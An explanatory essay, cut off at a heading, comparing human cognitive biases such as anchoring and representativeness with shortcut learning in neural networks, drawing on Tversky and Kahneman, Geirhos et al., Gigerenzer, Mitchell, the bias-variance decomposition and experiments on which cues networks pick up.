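# Whether heuristic shortcuts in learning systems produce errors like human cognitive biases

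## What heuristics, shortcuts and biases are

A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that ignores some of the available information. People use such rules constantly. Psychologists, beginning with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have catalogued the resulting errors since the 1970s and call them cognitive biases. Machine learning systems, which are programs that work out their own rules from examples, also learn simple rules that do well most of the time and fail in predictable ways. The errors of people and machines look similar in this respect, but they may not be the same phenomenon.

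Kahneman took part in a reader Q&A in late 2011, around the release of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to Farnam Street's December post *Daniel Kahneman Answers* (2011), the session ran on the Freakonomics blog and had 22 questions. One question that almost certainly came from it survives in a copy posted by bradm, a user of the forum LessWrong. In it, a reader named Peter Bennett asked whether systems like Siri, the voice assistant Apple had just launched, would develop human foibles, behave like the rational agents of old economics textbooks, or show other quirks that came from their own architecture. Bennett expected "emergent weirdness".

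Kahneman expected heuristic shortcuts to produce biases in both people and AI, "but the heuristics of AI are not necessarily the human ones". He reasoned that only deduction is certain, so wherever someone applies an inductive shortcut, you can look for cases where it fails. He also suggested asking which relevant factors a judgement leaves out and which irrelevant factors affect it, questions that apply equally well to people and programs.

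### Anchoring, a human example

The classic account of heuristics is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which begins with an example from vision. People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, which is reasonable because distant things look blurrier. But they overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything looks blurry, and underestimate them in very clear air. Anyone who knows the rule and the weather can predict the direction of the error.

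Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities in much the same way, and described three heuristics. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles that class. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from an initial value and adjust it, usually not far enough.

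To demonstrate anchoring, the experimenters asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subject to get a number between 0 and 100. The subject said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

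This error is visible without knowing the right answer. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given similar estimates. Instead, starting numbers 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart. The subjects were inconsistent because they had the same question and evidence, yet an irrelevant number changed their answers.

An anchor can also be a number that people work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, which would explain why both medians were far too low and why the ascending group's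 was lower.

The same explanation covers more than the wheel result, because it also predicts errors in opposite directions. Suppose one bet is to draw a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that is 90% red. The chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A second bet is to draw at least one red marble in seven tries, also with replacement, from a bag that is 10% red. The chance of winning is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. In a study by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman report, most people preferred the first bet to a simple 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the second, so they chose the worse odds both times. People would overrate the first bet if they started from 90% and didn't come down far enough, and underrate the second if they started from 10% and didn't go up far enough.

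Anchoring lets an irrelevant factor affect a judgment. Representativeness better illustrates how people can neglect a relevant one, in this case the proportion of each profession in a group. Subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition, but the two sets of answers were essentially the same. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, people answered 50% regardless of which mix they had been told.

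Researchers disagree about whether these findings show that people are bad at thinking. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes a long-running objection from the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that heuristics work well in their usual settings and that biases often come from using one in a setting it does not suit. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer goes further and argues that a "bias bias" has tainted the field's whole picture of people as systematically irrational. Most researchers seem to take a middle position. According to a survey of views that Kliegr and colleagues cite, the majority regard biases as faulty by-products of processes that otherwise work.

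Kliegr and colleagues quote an encyclopedia that calls a cognitive bias a systematic error "common to all human beings". Read literally, this would exclude machines by definition, whatever experiments showed. A more useful definition, not limited to humans, is that a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or consistency across equivalent descriptions. Because the norm is stated, someone who shares Gigerenzer's doubts can accept that the departure exists and still dispute that it is a mistake.

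### How a network learns a shortcut

Computer scientists also describe many failures of neural networks as, roughly, good rules applied in the wrong setting. A neural network is a program that uses a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual training process. Engineers fix the architecture (how the parts of the network connect) and set the parameters at random. They then feed in examples whose correct labels they know. A formula called the loss function measures how far each prediction is from the label, and an optimiser changes the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. After many repetitions, the network becomes good at predicting the labels.

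That procedure doesn't define what a cow is, so the network can learn any rule that gets the labels right. If most cows in the training photographs stand on pasture, "there is grass" is a pretty good rule. A network that relies on it may appear to classify cows well until someone shows it a cow on a beach. Networks can also make the opposite error, as when one labelled a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. So a network can use an irrelevant factor, the background, and neglect a relevant one, the animal, which are the two errors Kahneman's questions check for.

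Researchers call the grass in this example a spurious feature because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The features of the animal itself, which do determine the answer, are core features. The move from pasture to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. They sort rules by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is called overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only when the data change in some systematic way, whereas the intended solution still works after such a change. Shortcuts are easy to miss because engineers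 usually test a network on a random portion of their own data held back from training. If a network has learned to recognize cows by the grass they stand on, this test won't reveal the problem, because the cows in the held-back photographs are standing on grass too.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have worked: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. People go by shape, but the network went by location, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. The researchers concede that which solution counts as "intended" depends on the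 observer, and Gigerenzer raises the same difficulty about the norms used to judge human reasoning.

Geirhos and colleagues note that similar failures occur in animals and students. In one story, rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the different paints. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so the story is best treated as an anecdote. The student example is better documented: education researchers use the term "surface learning" for rote memorisation that earns good marks on multiple-choice exams but typically fails on essay questions. From such examples, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to learning systems in general. Two examples chosen because they fit can't establish that, but they do make it hard to see shortcuts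 as peculiar to machines.

### Four meanings of "bias"

The grass rule and the wheel of fortune both involve something people call bias, but the word has several meanings in this debate, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

Cognitive bias, as defined above, is a pattern in judgements measured against a norm. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Shape, pixel count and location all fitted the star and moon images, so the data alone could not determine which one the learner used. Geirhos and colleagues trace such preferences to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. They note that a convolutional network would not have relied on location, because its design makes location hard to use. An inductive bias is not an error in itself, and theorists argue that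 learning is impossible without one.

Statistical bias is a property of an estimator, a procedure for estimating some quantity from data. It is the difference between the procedure's average estimate over many samples and the true value, or E[θ̂] − θ, where θ̂ is the estimate and θ the true value. A bathroom scale is biased in this sense if it reads a kilogram heavy on average, but not if its readings scatter widely and average out to your true weight. Cognitive bias can occur without statistical bias. Suppose the wheel of fortune pulled half of a crowd's estimates too low and the other half too high by the same amount. Every person would have anchored, but the crowd's average estimate would be right.

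Bias can also mean unfair treatment of groups, which is probably what most people have in mind when they read about biased AI. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions to predict strong candidates from their résumés, and the tool favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women college. Geirhos and colleagues count some, but not all, of this unfairness as shortcut learning. Unfairness can also occur without statistical bias. A tool that predicted the old hiring decisions perfectly would have no statistical bias as a predictor of those decisions, but it would repeat any unfairness in them.

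### Three strengths of the analogy

When someone says that machine errors are "analogous" to human biases, they could be making a modest claim or a very ambitious one.

The modest claim is that people and machines both make systematic errors. Supporting it requires a norm and a departure from that norm that repeats under known conditions and doesn't average out as noise. The cow classifier meets this standard. Kahneman's answer supports only this modest claim, since he said that biases will appear in both and left open whether they would match. He was talking about the Siri of 2011, though, and a match seems much more likely in later models trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

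A stronger claim is that people and machines err in the same direction on the same problems. The cow classifier doesn't support this claim, because people have little trouble recognising a cow on a beach. Testing the claim requires giving people and machines the same problem and recording the direction of their errors. Researchers have given anchoring questions to language models, and the United Nations question shows how to score the answers. People's median estimate rose by 20 points when the starting number went from 10 to 65. A model whose median rose by 10 points would have a signed bias score of +10, because the shift is in the human direction, and a model whose median fell by 10 would score −10. Recording only the size of the shift would make the two models look equally human-like. The test also needs more than one problem, because a model with its own quirks will agree with people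 on some problems by luck.

The strongest claim is that people and machines err for the same reason. Matching answers alone can't establish this. A language model might give anchored estimates because it starts from a number and adjusts too little, or because it reproduces the many anchored estimates by people in its training text. Similarly, the rats seemed to be using colour vision but were using smell. Changing the conditions would provide better evidence. If the cause is the same, whatever strengthens or weakens the error in people should do the same in the machine, and the explanation should predict the machine's errors on new problems, as insufficient adjustment does for the two marble bets.

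Two things complicate the comparison with human biases. First, accounts of human heuristics have changed. By 2003 Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, was describing heuristics in terms of attribute substitution, which roughly means answering an easier question in place of the one asked. Anyone who claims that a model errs "for the human reason" therefore has to specify which account of that reason they rely on. Second, a shared cause does not guarantee a shared error. Suppose two learners follow the same rule, judging distance by sharpness, but one was trained in fog and the other in clear mountain air. In light haze, the first will guess too near and the second too far.

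## Theory and simulation of biased learners

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no preferences, one that simply followed its data, could not generalise at all. Such preferences are called inductive biases. If he was right, removing them all would not fix a learner that latches on to grass or location, because it could no longer generalise.

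### A learner with no preferences

Mitchell's argument starts from the set of all rules that fit the training examples, which he called the version space. These rules all give the same answers for the training examples but differ on examples the learner hasn't seen. Since they all fit the data, the learner needs some other basis for favouring some of them when it predicts a new case. It could avoid choosing by only storing the training examples, but then it couldn't predict new cases.

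Suppose a learner must label four unseen cases "yes" or "no". There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, all consistent with what the learner has already seen, and each case is "yes" in eight of them. A learner that gives every labelling equal weight therefore has no basis for preferring either answer on any case, and more data doesn't help it predict the cases that are still unseen. If the first case turns out to be "yes", eight labellings are ruled out, and each of the other three cases is "yes" in four of the remaining eight.

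Guessing doesn't help on average either. Answering "yes" to all four cases gets four right under one labelling, three right under four labellings, two right under six, one right under four, and none right under one. The average is two, and it is the same for any other set of guesses.

In 1996, David Wolpert proved that any two learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside the training data when their errors are averaged over every possible labelling with equal weight. This is one of the no-free-lunch theorems. By this measure, a sensible algorithm does no better than one that finds the obvious pattern and predicts the opposite.

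This result depends heavily on the equal weighting, which amounts to assuming a world in which old cases carry no information about new ones. Twenty yes-or-no cases have more than a million possible labellings, and only two of those give every case the same label. Photographs of cows, by contrast, come from a world with regularities. Where there are regularities, a learner whose preferences match them will beat one whose preferences don't. Wolpert's theorem is compatible with this, because it rules out only a learner that is best in every conceivable world. *Cognitive success* (2014), a paper on how to justify methods of reasoning, traces this point to David Hume and adds that the positive results about induction hold either under restrictive conditions or only in the infinitely long run.

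Mitchell listed some preferences that might be useful, such as using factual knowledge of the subject, favoring simplicity, and drawing analogies with things already learned. But none of them follows from his argument, which shows only that a learner needs some preference.

### How a bias can lower error

Statisticians have a more precise account of when a preference helps. Imagine training the same learner many times, on different samples of the same size. Its expected squared error when it predicts a new observation splits into three parts:

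expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here means statistical bias, the difference between a learner's average prediction and the true average outcome. Variance measures how much the learner's predictions scatter around their own average from one training sample to the next. Noise is the random variation in the outcome itself, which no learner could predict.

The mean of a quantity can be estimated by averaging n observations or by halving that average. If the true mean is 2 and each observation has a variance of 9, the plain average is unbiased and has a variance of 9/n. The halved average has an expected value of 1, so its squared bias is 1, but its variance is only 9/(4n) because halving a number divides its variance by four.

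| Observations | Error of the average (bias² + variance) | Error of half the average (bias² + variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 |
| 90 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 + 0.025 = 1.025 |

The errors include no noise term because the target is the mean. If the target were the next single observation, all four errors would be 9 higher.

With three observations, the biased estimate has over 40% less error than the plain average, but with 90 it has about ten times as much. More data shrinks the variance of both estimates but not the bias, so the plain average has the lower error from the seventh observation onward.

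### Less-is-more results

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring some information can make predictions more accurate, even with unlimited information and time to think, because it reduces variance. This is a stronger claim than the usual defense of rules of thumb, which is that they save a lot of effort in exchange for some accuracy.

In their first example, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves fitted the sample better, but predictions for other days improved only up to a fourth-degree polynomial and then got worse, because the more complex curves were fitting random variation in the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a cubic, which let them measure bias and variance separately. A quadratic is biased here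 because it can't reproduce a cubic, but it still predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which can and is therefore unbiased.

The main heuristic here is take-the-best, a model of how people decide which of two things is higher on some scale, such as size or likelihood. To decide which of two cities has more people, for example, you check one cue at a time, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league, starting with the cue that has most often been right. You stop at the first cue on which the cities differ and choose the city it favors, ignoring the remaining cues.

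Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule in 1999 on 20 data sets, with tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared it with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally, and with multiple regression, which finds the best-fitting weight for every cue. Each method learned from half of the data and made predictions about the other half.

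| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression ranked first on the old data and last on the new data, which surprised almost everyone. When the researchers polled audiences at their talks, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 percentage points below regression.

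Some methods are harder to beat than regression, so Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) ran the city task with a small neural network and several other flexible methods. These outperformed take-the-best when the training sample was large. But Chater's team had scored every method partly on the cities it had learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton scored them only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed them at every sample size. The network had only three layers and learned from a list of cities, so this is weak evidence about today's very large networks.

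Gigerenzer and Brighton's own analysis doesn't quite support reading these results as proof that statistical bias helps a learner. They compared take-the-best with a greedier version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each one, taking account of how the cues overlap. Take-the-best won in one artificial environment and lost in another, and in both the difference came almost entirely from variance, not bias. Take-the-best's advantage, where it had one, came from ignoring how the cues depend on each other, which is an inductive bias but need not produce a statistical one.

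A larger comparison was less favorable to heuristics. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) tested methods on 63 data sets on subjects from biology to sport. When every method trained on half of the objects, logistic regression (a relative of multiple regression for either-or outcomes) got 74.7% right, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. A rule that used a single cue for everything got 73.4%, only slightly less than logistic regression, which used all the cues. Tallying was generally the most accurate method only when there were very few training examples.

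Şimşek and Buckmann explain mathematically why simple rules do so well with few examples. Tallying only has to learn which way each cue points. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time. After one example, the learner has the direction right with probability 0.8, so its chance of deciding the next case correctly is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three examples the chance is about 0.74, and more data can never raise it above 0.8. A method that also estimates weights can improve more, but it needs much more data to do so.

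### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics sometimes outperform other methods but deny that they do so by ignoring information. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, its expectations before seeing data, and then updates it. Parpart and colleagues proved that Bayesian inference becomes tallying or take-the-best when certain priors become infinitely strong.

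Their derivation for tallying builds on ridge regression, a standard technique that chooses the cue weights w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y holds the outcomes and X the cues. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training data, and the second penalises large weights. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ corresponds to a stronger prior expectation that the weights are close to zero.

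Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the learner already knows whether each cue counts for or against an option. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, and the ratios between them approach 1. Only the ratios matter when choosing between two options, so in the limit every cue counts equally, which is tallying, and the training data have no influence. For take-the-best they used a different prior, which suppresses information about how cues vary together but keeps information about how well each cue predicts on its own.

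This puts regression at one end of a scale and a heuristic at the other, with a range of learners in between. Parpart and colleagues tested that range on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, and intermediate learners did best in all of them. In the version with known cue directions, this held for every size of training sample, and the regression end of the scale also beat tallying. In their reanalysis of one of the original tasks, predicting house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

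The halved average is a simple example of the same point. Halving applies the same correction however much data there is. A Bayesian who expected the mean to be around 0, give or take 2, would instead multiply the sample average by 4/(4 + 9/n), which is about 0.57 with three observations and 0.98 with 90. The resulting errors are 1.71 and 0.098, both lower than with either of the original methods. This prior suits the problem, and a badly chosen one would do worse.

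The caveat that the Bayesian guarantee holds only if the prior is right also applies to Parpart and colleagues' simulations. Their curves show that some intermediate strength of the prior would have beaten the heuristic on every data set, but a learner would still have to find that strength from limited data. A follow-up, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022), offers one practical solution. It fits a heuristic first, then pulls the regression weights towards the heuristic's answer instead of towards zero.

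The disagreement affects how to respond when a rule produces errors. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information is often a strength. If Parpart and colleagues are right, though, it is usually better to loosen the rule as data accumulate than to keep it rigid or discard it.

### Biases from limited computation

A learner can run short of computation as well as data, and several groups have built simulated learners that make humanlike errors when computation is limited.

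Falk Lieder and colleagues (2018) modeled anchoring. In their model, as *Pause before action* (2025) describes it, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. The person accepts or rejects each change at random, but is more likely to accept it the more plausible the new value is and the less plausible the old one. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the estimate. But each step takes time and later steps improve the estimate less and less, so it makes sense to stop early, which leaves the estimate too close to the anchor.

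Invented numbers can illustrate this for the wheel of fortune experiment. Suppose each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance on average. Two groups that start 55 points apart, at 10 and 65, will still be about 19 points apart after ten steps. Tversky and Kahneman's groups ended up 20 apart. The numbers were chosen to produce this match, but the account also makes a testable prediction that the gap should shrink when extra steps become more worthwhile. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, which is a problem for the account unless the subjects knew too little about the answer for further thought to help.

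*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a related model that updates its beliefs by drawing samples until it meets a criterion. With few samples, it stays near an external anchor if it has one, and otherwise tends to repeat its previous answer. According to *The samplr package*, both errors are stronger in children and older adults, who have fewer cognitive resources on average. This is consistent with the errors coming from drawing few samples, though age groups differ in many other ways.

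*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes base-rate neglect as underweighting prior information. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* by training small neural networks to estimate probabilities across many problems. A network with too little capacity to learn Bayes' rule in full did best by concentrating on whichever of its two inputs had been more informative in training, and it underused the other.

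Consider a learner that can use either the base rate or the evidence, but not both. In training, the base rate always lies between 45% and 55%, while the evidence often favours one answer by ten to one, so the learner comes to use the evidence. It is then given a condition that affects 1% of people and a test result that favours the condition by ten to one. The correct probability is about 9%, but the learner answers 91%. If the base rates had varied widely in training and the evidence had been weak, it would have made the opposite mistake and ignored the evidence. Being limited to one input therefore doesn't produce a human bias by itself, because the direction of the error also depends on the training problems.

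Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, asked where heuristics come from in the first place. Their model learns a decision strategy by practising on many related problems, while economising on computation. Nobody builds a heuristic into it. What it learns depends on what it has to go on:

- If it has the correct ranking of the cues but not their weights, it learns to decide on the top cue alone.
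- If it has only the direction of each cue, it learns to weight them equally.
- If it has neither, it learns a separate weight for each cue.

Binz and colleagues illustrate the first two strategies with a choice between a film with a higher rating and one with a known director and an Oscar. If rating is the best guide, deciding on one reason picks the first film, while counting cues picks the second. Deciding on one reason ignores the other cues, and counting gives every cue equal weight, so either strategy goes wrong when weighting all the cues by importance would have changed the answer. Earlier studies of whether people use such heuristics had mixed results, and Binz and colleagues suggest this is because the studies gave people different information. In their three experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic where the model predicted one.

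That is better evidence than a simulation that reproduces a known bias, since researchers who already know the human result can usually find some limit that generates it. These models all show that limited computation is enough to produce a human-looking error, but not that it causes the error in people, let alone in a large AI system with different limits. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, point out that machines mostly don't face the shortages of time, computing power and communication that shaped human thinking. If those shortages explain a human bias, a machine without them would share it only for some other reason, such as having learned from human text.

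### Shortcuts as clever cues

Fabi and Hagendorff nevertheless see a close parallel between human heuristics and the shortcuts that networks learn. They suggest that a shortcut may be the artificial counterpart of a "one-clever-cue" heuristic, in which an animal or a person acts on a single helpful cue. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land.

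Fabi and Hagendorff give the example of a network that classified chest X-rays well until it received images from a new hospital. It had been relying on a metal token that appeared in the original hospital's scans. They argue that the network had found a valid method for the data it had, and that the experimenters were at fault for not supplying enough variety. They say the same of the network that recognises cows only on grass. They don't regard relying on shortcuts as good enough, and agree that networks should aim for deeper understanding, but they think shortcuts partly explain the success of image classifiers.

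The parallel helps explain why a shortcut can be so accurate and so brittle at once, but it has limits. Any rule that fits the training data is well adapted to that data, so calling it "ecologically rational" there adds very little. The environment that matters is the one where people will use the classifier. The cues also differ. Keeping the gaze angle constant brings the fielder to the ball because of how balls fly, whereas a metal token has no such connection to pneumonia. The phrase "one clever cue" covers both cases, although in the terms used for classifiers, the fielder relies on something like a core feature and the network on a spurious one.

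Fabi and Hagendorff propose building human cognitive biases into machines, especially for uncertain and changing conditions with little data. They call their ideas tentative and found few direct tests of them. In one, Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa (2018) gave a spam filter two human habits. The first was the logical mistake of treating "if A, then B" as if it also meant "if B, then A". The second was assuming that a thing with one name can't also have another. The modified filter beat existing methods on small and unbalanced data sets.

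### From "some bias" to "this bias"

Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, offer a definition that keeps the question of whether something is a bias apart from the question of whether it is bad. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. A fair coin treats heads and tails alike, and a biased coin doesn't, which is no criticism of the coin. They sort AI biases into three main types:

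- Error biases break the match between a model and the thing it represents, as when a scale reads a kilogram heavy.
- Inequality biases treat members of different groups differently, whether those are groups of people or of data points.
- Process biases depart from an ideal way of reasoning, such as logic or probability theory. Anchoring belongs here.

Mitchell's learner is biased because it favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Waters and Honenberger observe that this is a very limited sense of "bias". Once background knowledge is taken into account, the evidence may support favouring one rule.

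They also point out that little follows from the need for some bias. In the example with four unseen cases, one of the 16 labellings is entirely right and one is entirely wrong. A learner that prefers the wrong labelling is just as biased, in Mitchell's sense, as one that prefers the right labelling, and arguably worse off than one that declines to answer.

The same goes for trading bias against variance. Halving the average helped with three observations, but adding 1 to it instead would introduce a bias of the same size without reducing the variance, raising the error from 3 to 4. Halving doesn't always help either. With three observations, it beats the plain average only if the true mean lies between −3 and 3. If the true mean were 10, halving would raise the error from 3 to 25.75. Anyone who halves the average therefore needs a reason to believe the true mean is in that range.

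Waters and Honenberger describe a hotel concierge who knows that all practising doctors have medical licences, notices that many guests have licences, and concludes that these guests are practising doctors. They are actually researchers attending a pharmaceutical conference. The concierge has made the same logical mistake that Taniguchi and colleagues built into their spam filter. The mistake helped the filter but led the concierge to a false conclusion, and nobody could have predicted which would happen from a general argument about the value of bias.

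Even a helpful bias is justified only provisionally. Waters and Honenberger note that a method with the same low variance and less bias would generally be preferable.

These results do little to defend the grass rule. Mitchell's argument shows that a network needs some reason to prefer one rule over another, but applies equally to a network that prefers the shape of the cow. The bias-variance results don't settle the matter either, because the usual calculation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Most of the less-is-more contests assume this too, since they split a single data set in two.

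A few contests test methods on a later period, which is closer to a real change in conditions. Gigerenzer and Brighton report one in which investment methods could learn from ten years of stock data and were then tested on the following month. Dividing the money equally among the options, which requires no data, ranked first of 15 methods on one measure of returns and fifth on another. That supports equal division for those investments. A similar defense of the grass rule would require comparing it with the alternatives on the photographs the classifier will be used on. The comparison would have to include any error added by removing the rule, since theorists have proved that removing a spurious feature can raise error.

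## Laboratory experiments on the cues networks and people use

A network that recognises cows by the grass may do so because grass was the most reliable cue in its training photographs. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by using training sets, like the stars and moons, in which several cues predict the label equally well.

### Which cue a network picks up

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built such a test and named it WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the original, a person sorts cards by a hidden rule and has to adapt when the examiner changes it. The machine version has no rule changes and only checks which rule a network has learned.

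Suppose the images vary in colour and shape. The training set contains only red squares, labelled 1, green ellipses, labelled 2, and blue triangles, labelled 3. A network can label all of these correctly using colour alone or shape alone. The test uses the combinations left out of training. A network that labels a blue square 3 is going by colour, and one that labels it 1 is going by shape. A cue's score is how often the network's answers match that cue across all combinations. With three labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33% for every other cue, because each of the other cues agrees with colour a third of the time.

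In the first experiment, simple drawings varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. The researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each one ten times from different random starting points. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer ignored the other features, while ResNet20 made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead.

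The second experiment used photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the equally good cues. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no cue dominated the way colour had. The three cues together didn't fully account for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled. In practice, if most of the older people in a training set belong to one ethnic group, a network meant to judge age could judge ethnicity instead.

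Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to how simple each cue is. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with under 1% error on the training data. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a version with 273,000 parameters couldn't learn orientation.

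Earlier theoretical work suggests why simplicity should matter. If you set a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular rule f is at most roughly

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of the rule, and a and b are constants. With a = 1, ten more units of complexity lower this ceiling about a thousandfold. Simple rules should therefore take up much more of the space of possible parameters, which makes training more likely to end at one of them.

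Scimeca and colleagues checked this by disturbing the parameters of networks that already used a particular cue, then retraining them on the ambiguous drawings. Networks that used colour went back to colour even after large disturbances. Networks that used shape, size or orientation tended to switch to colour, and the larger the disturbance, the more they switched.

The account fits the drawings well, but its measure of simplicity is not independent of what it explains. A cue counts as simple if a small ResNet can learn it, and colour is almost given in the input, which lists the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The complexity estimates also cover only the drawings, so for the faces the explanation relies on the plausible guess that the networks were using skin colour.

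### Easy cues against reliable ones

Real cues are rarely equally reliable, and the easiest one for a network to extract may not be the best predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how easy a cue is to extract, which they call availability, and how well it predicts, which they call predictivity.

The researchers began with artificial data in which each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable. They mixed both features into 100 input values, amplifying the shortcut's signal. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut somewhat, so they measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale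 from −1 to 1.

When the features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If the difference in strength was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less reliable. In one such case, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the stronger feature. Linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, had little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

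Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified two-layer network. In their formula, the feature with the larger value of a × μ has more influence, where a is the strength of the feature's signal and μ is how far each class's average lies from zero, in standard deviations. More reliable features have a larger μ, about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The proof depends on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

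Something similar happens with pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched images, such as a waterbird on land, fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy on these images improved when the researchers made the bird larger, removed patches of scenery or took the colour out of the background. This may explain part of the problem with the cows, since a pasture usually fills more of a photograph than the cow does.

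Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic concerns how easily examples come to mind, while Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. In both cases, something easy displaces something informative. Researchers have no agreed measure of how easily a network can extract a feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions of a simple feature, including one that varies slowly across the input, one that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network, and one with low Kolmogorov complexity. Without an independent measure, researchers may call a cue "available" just because networks use it.

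### Judging sentences by their words

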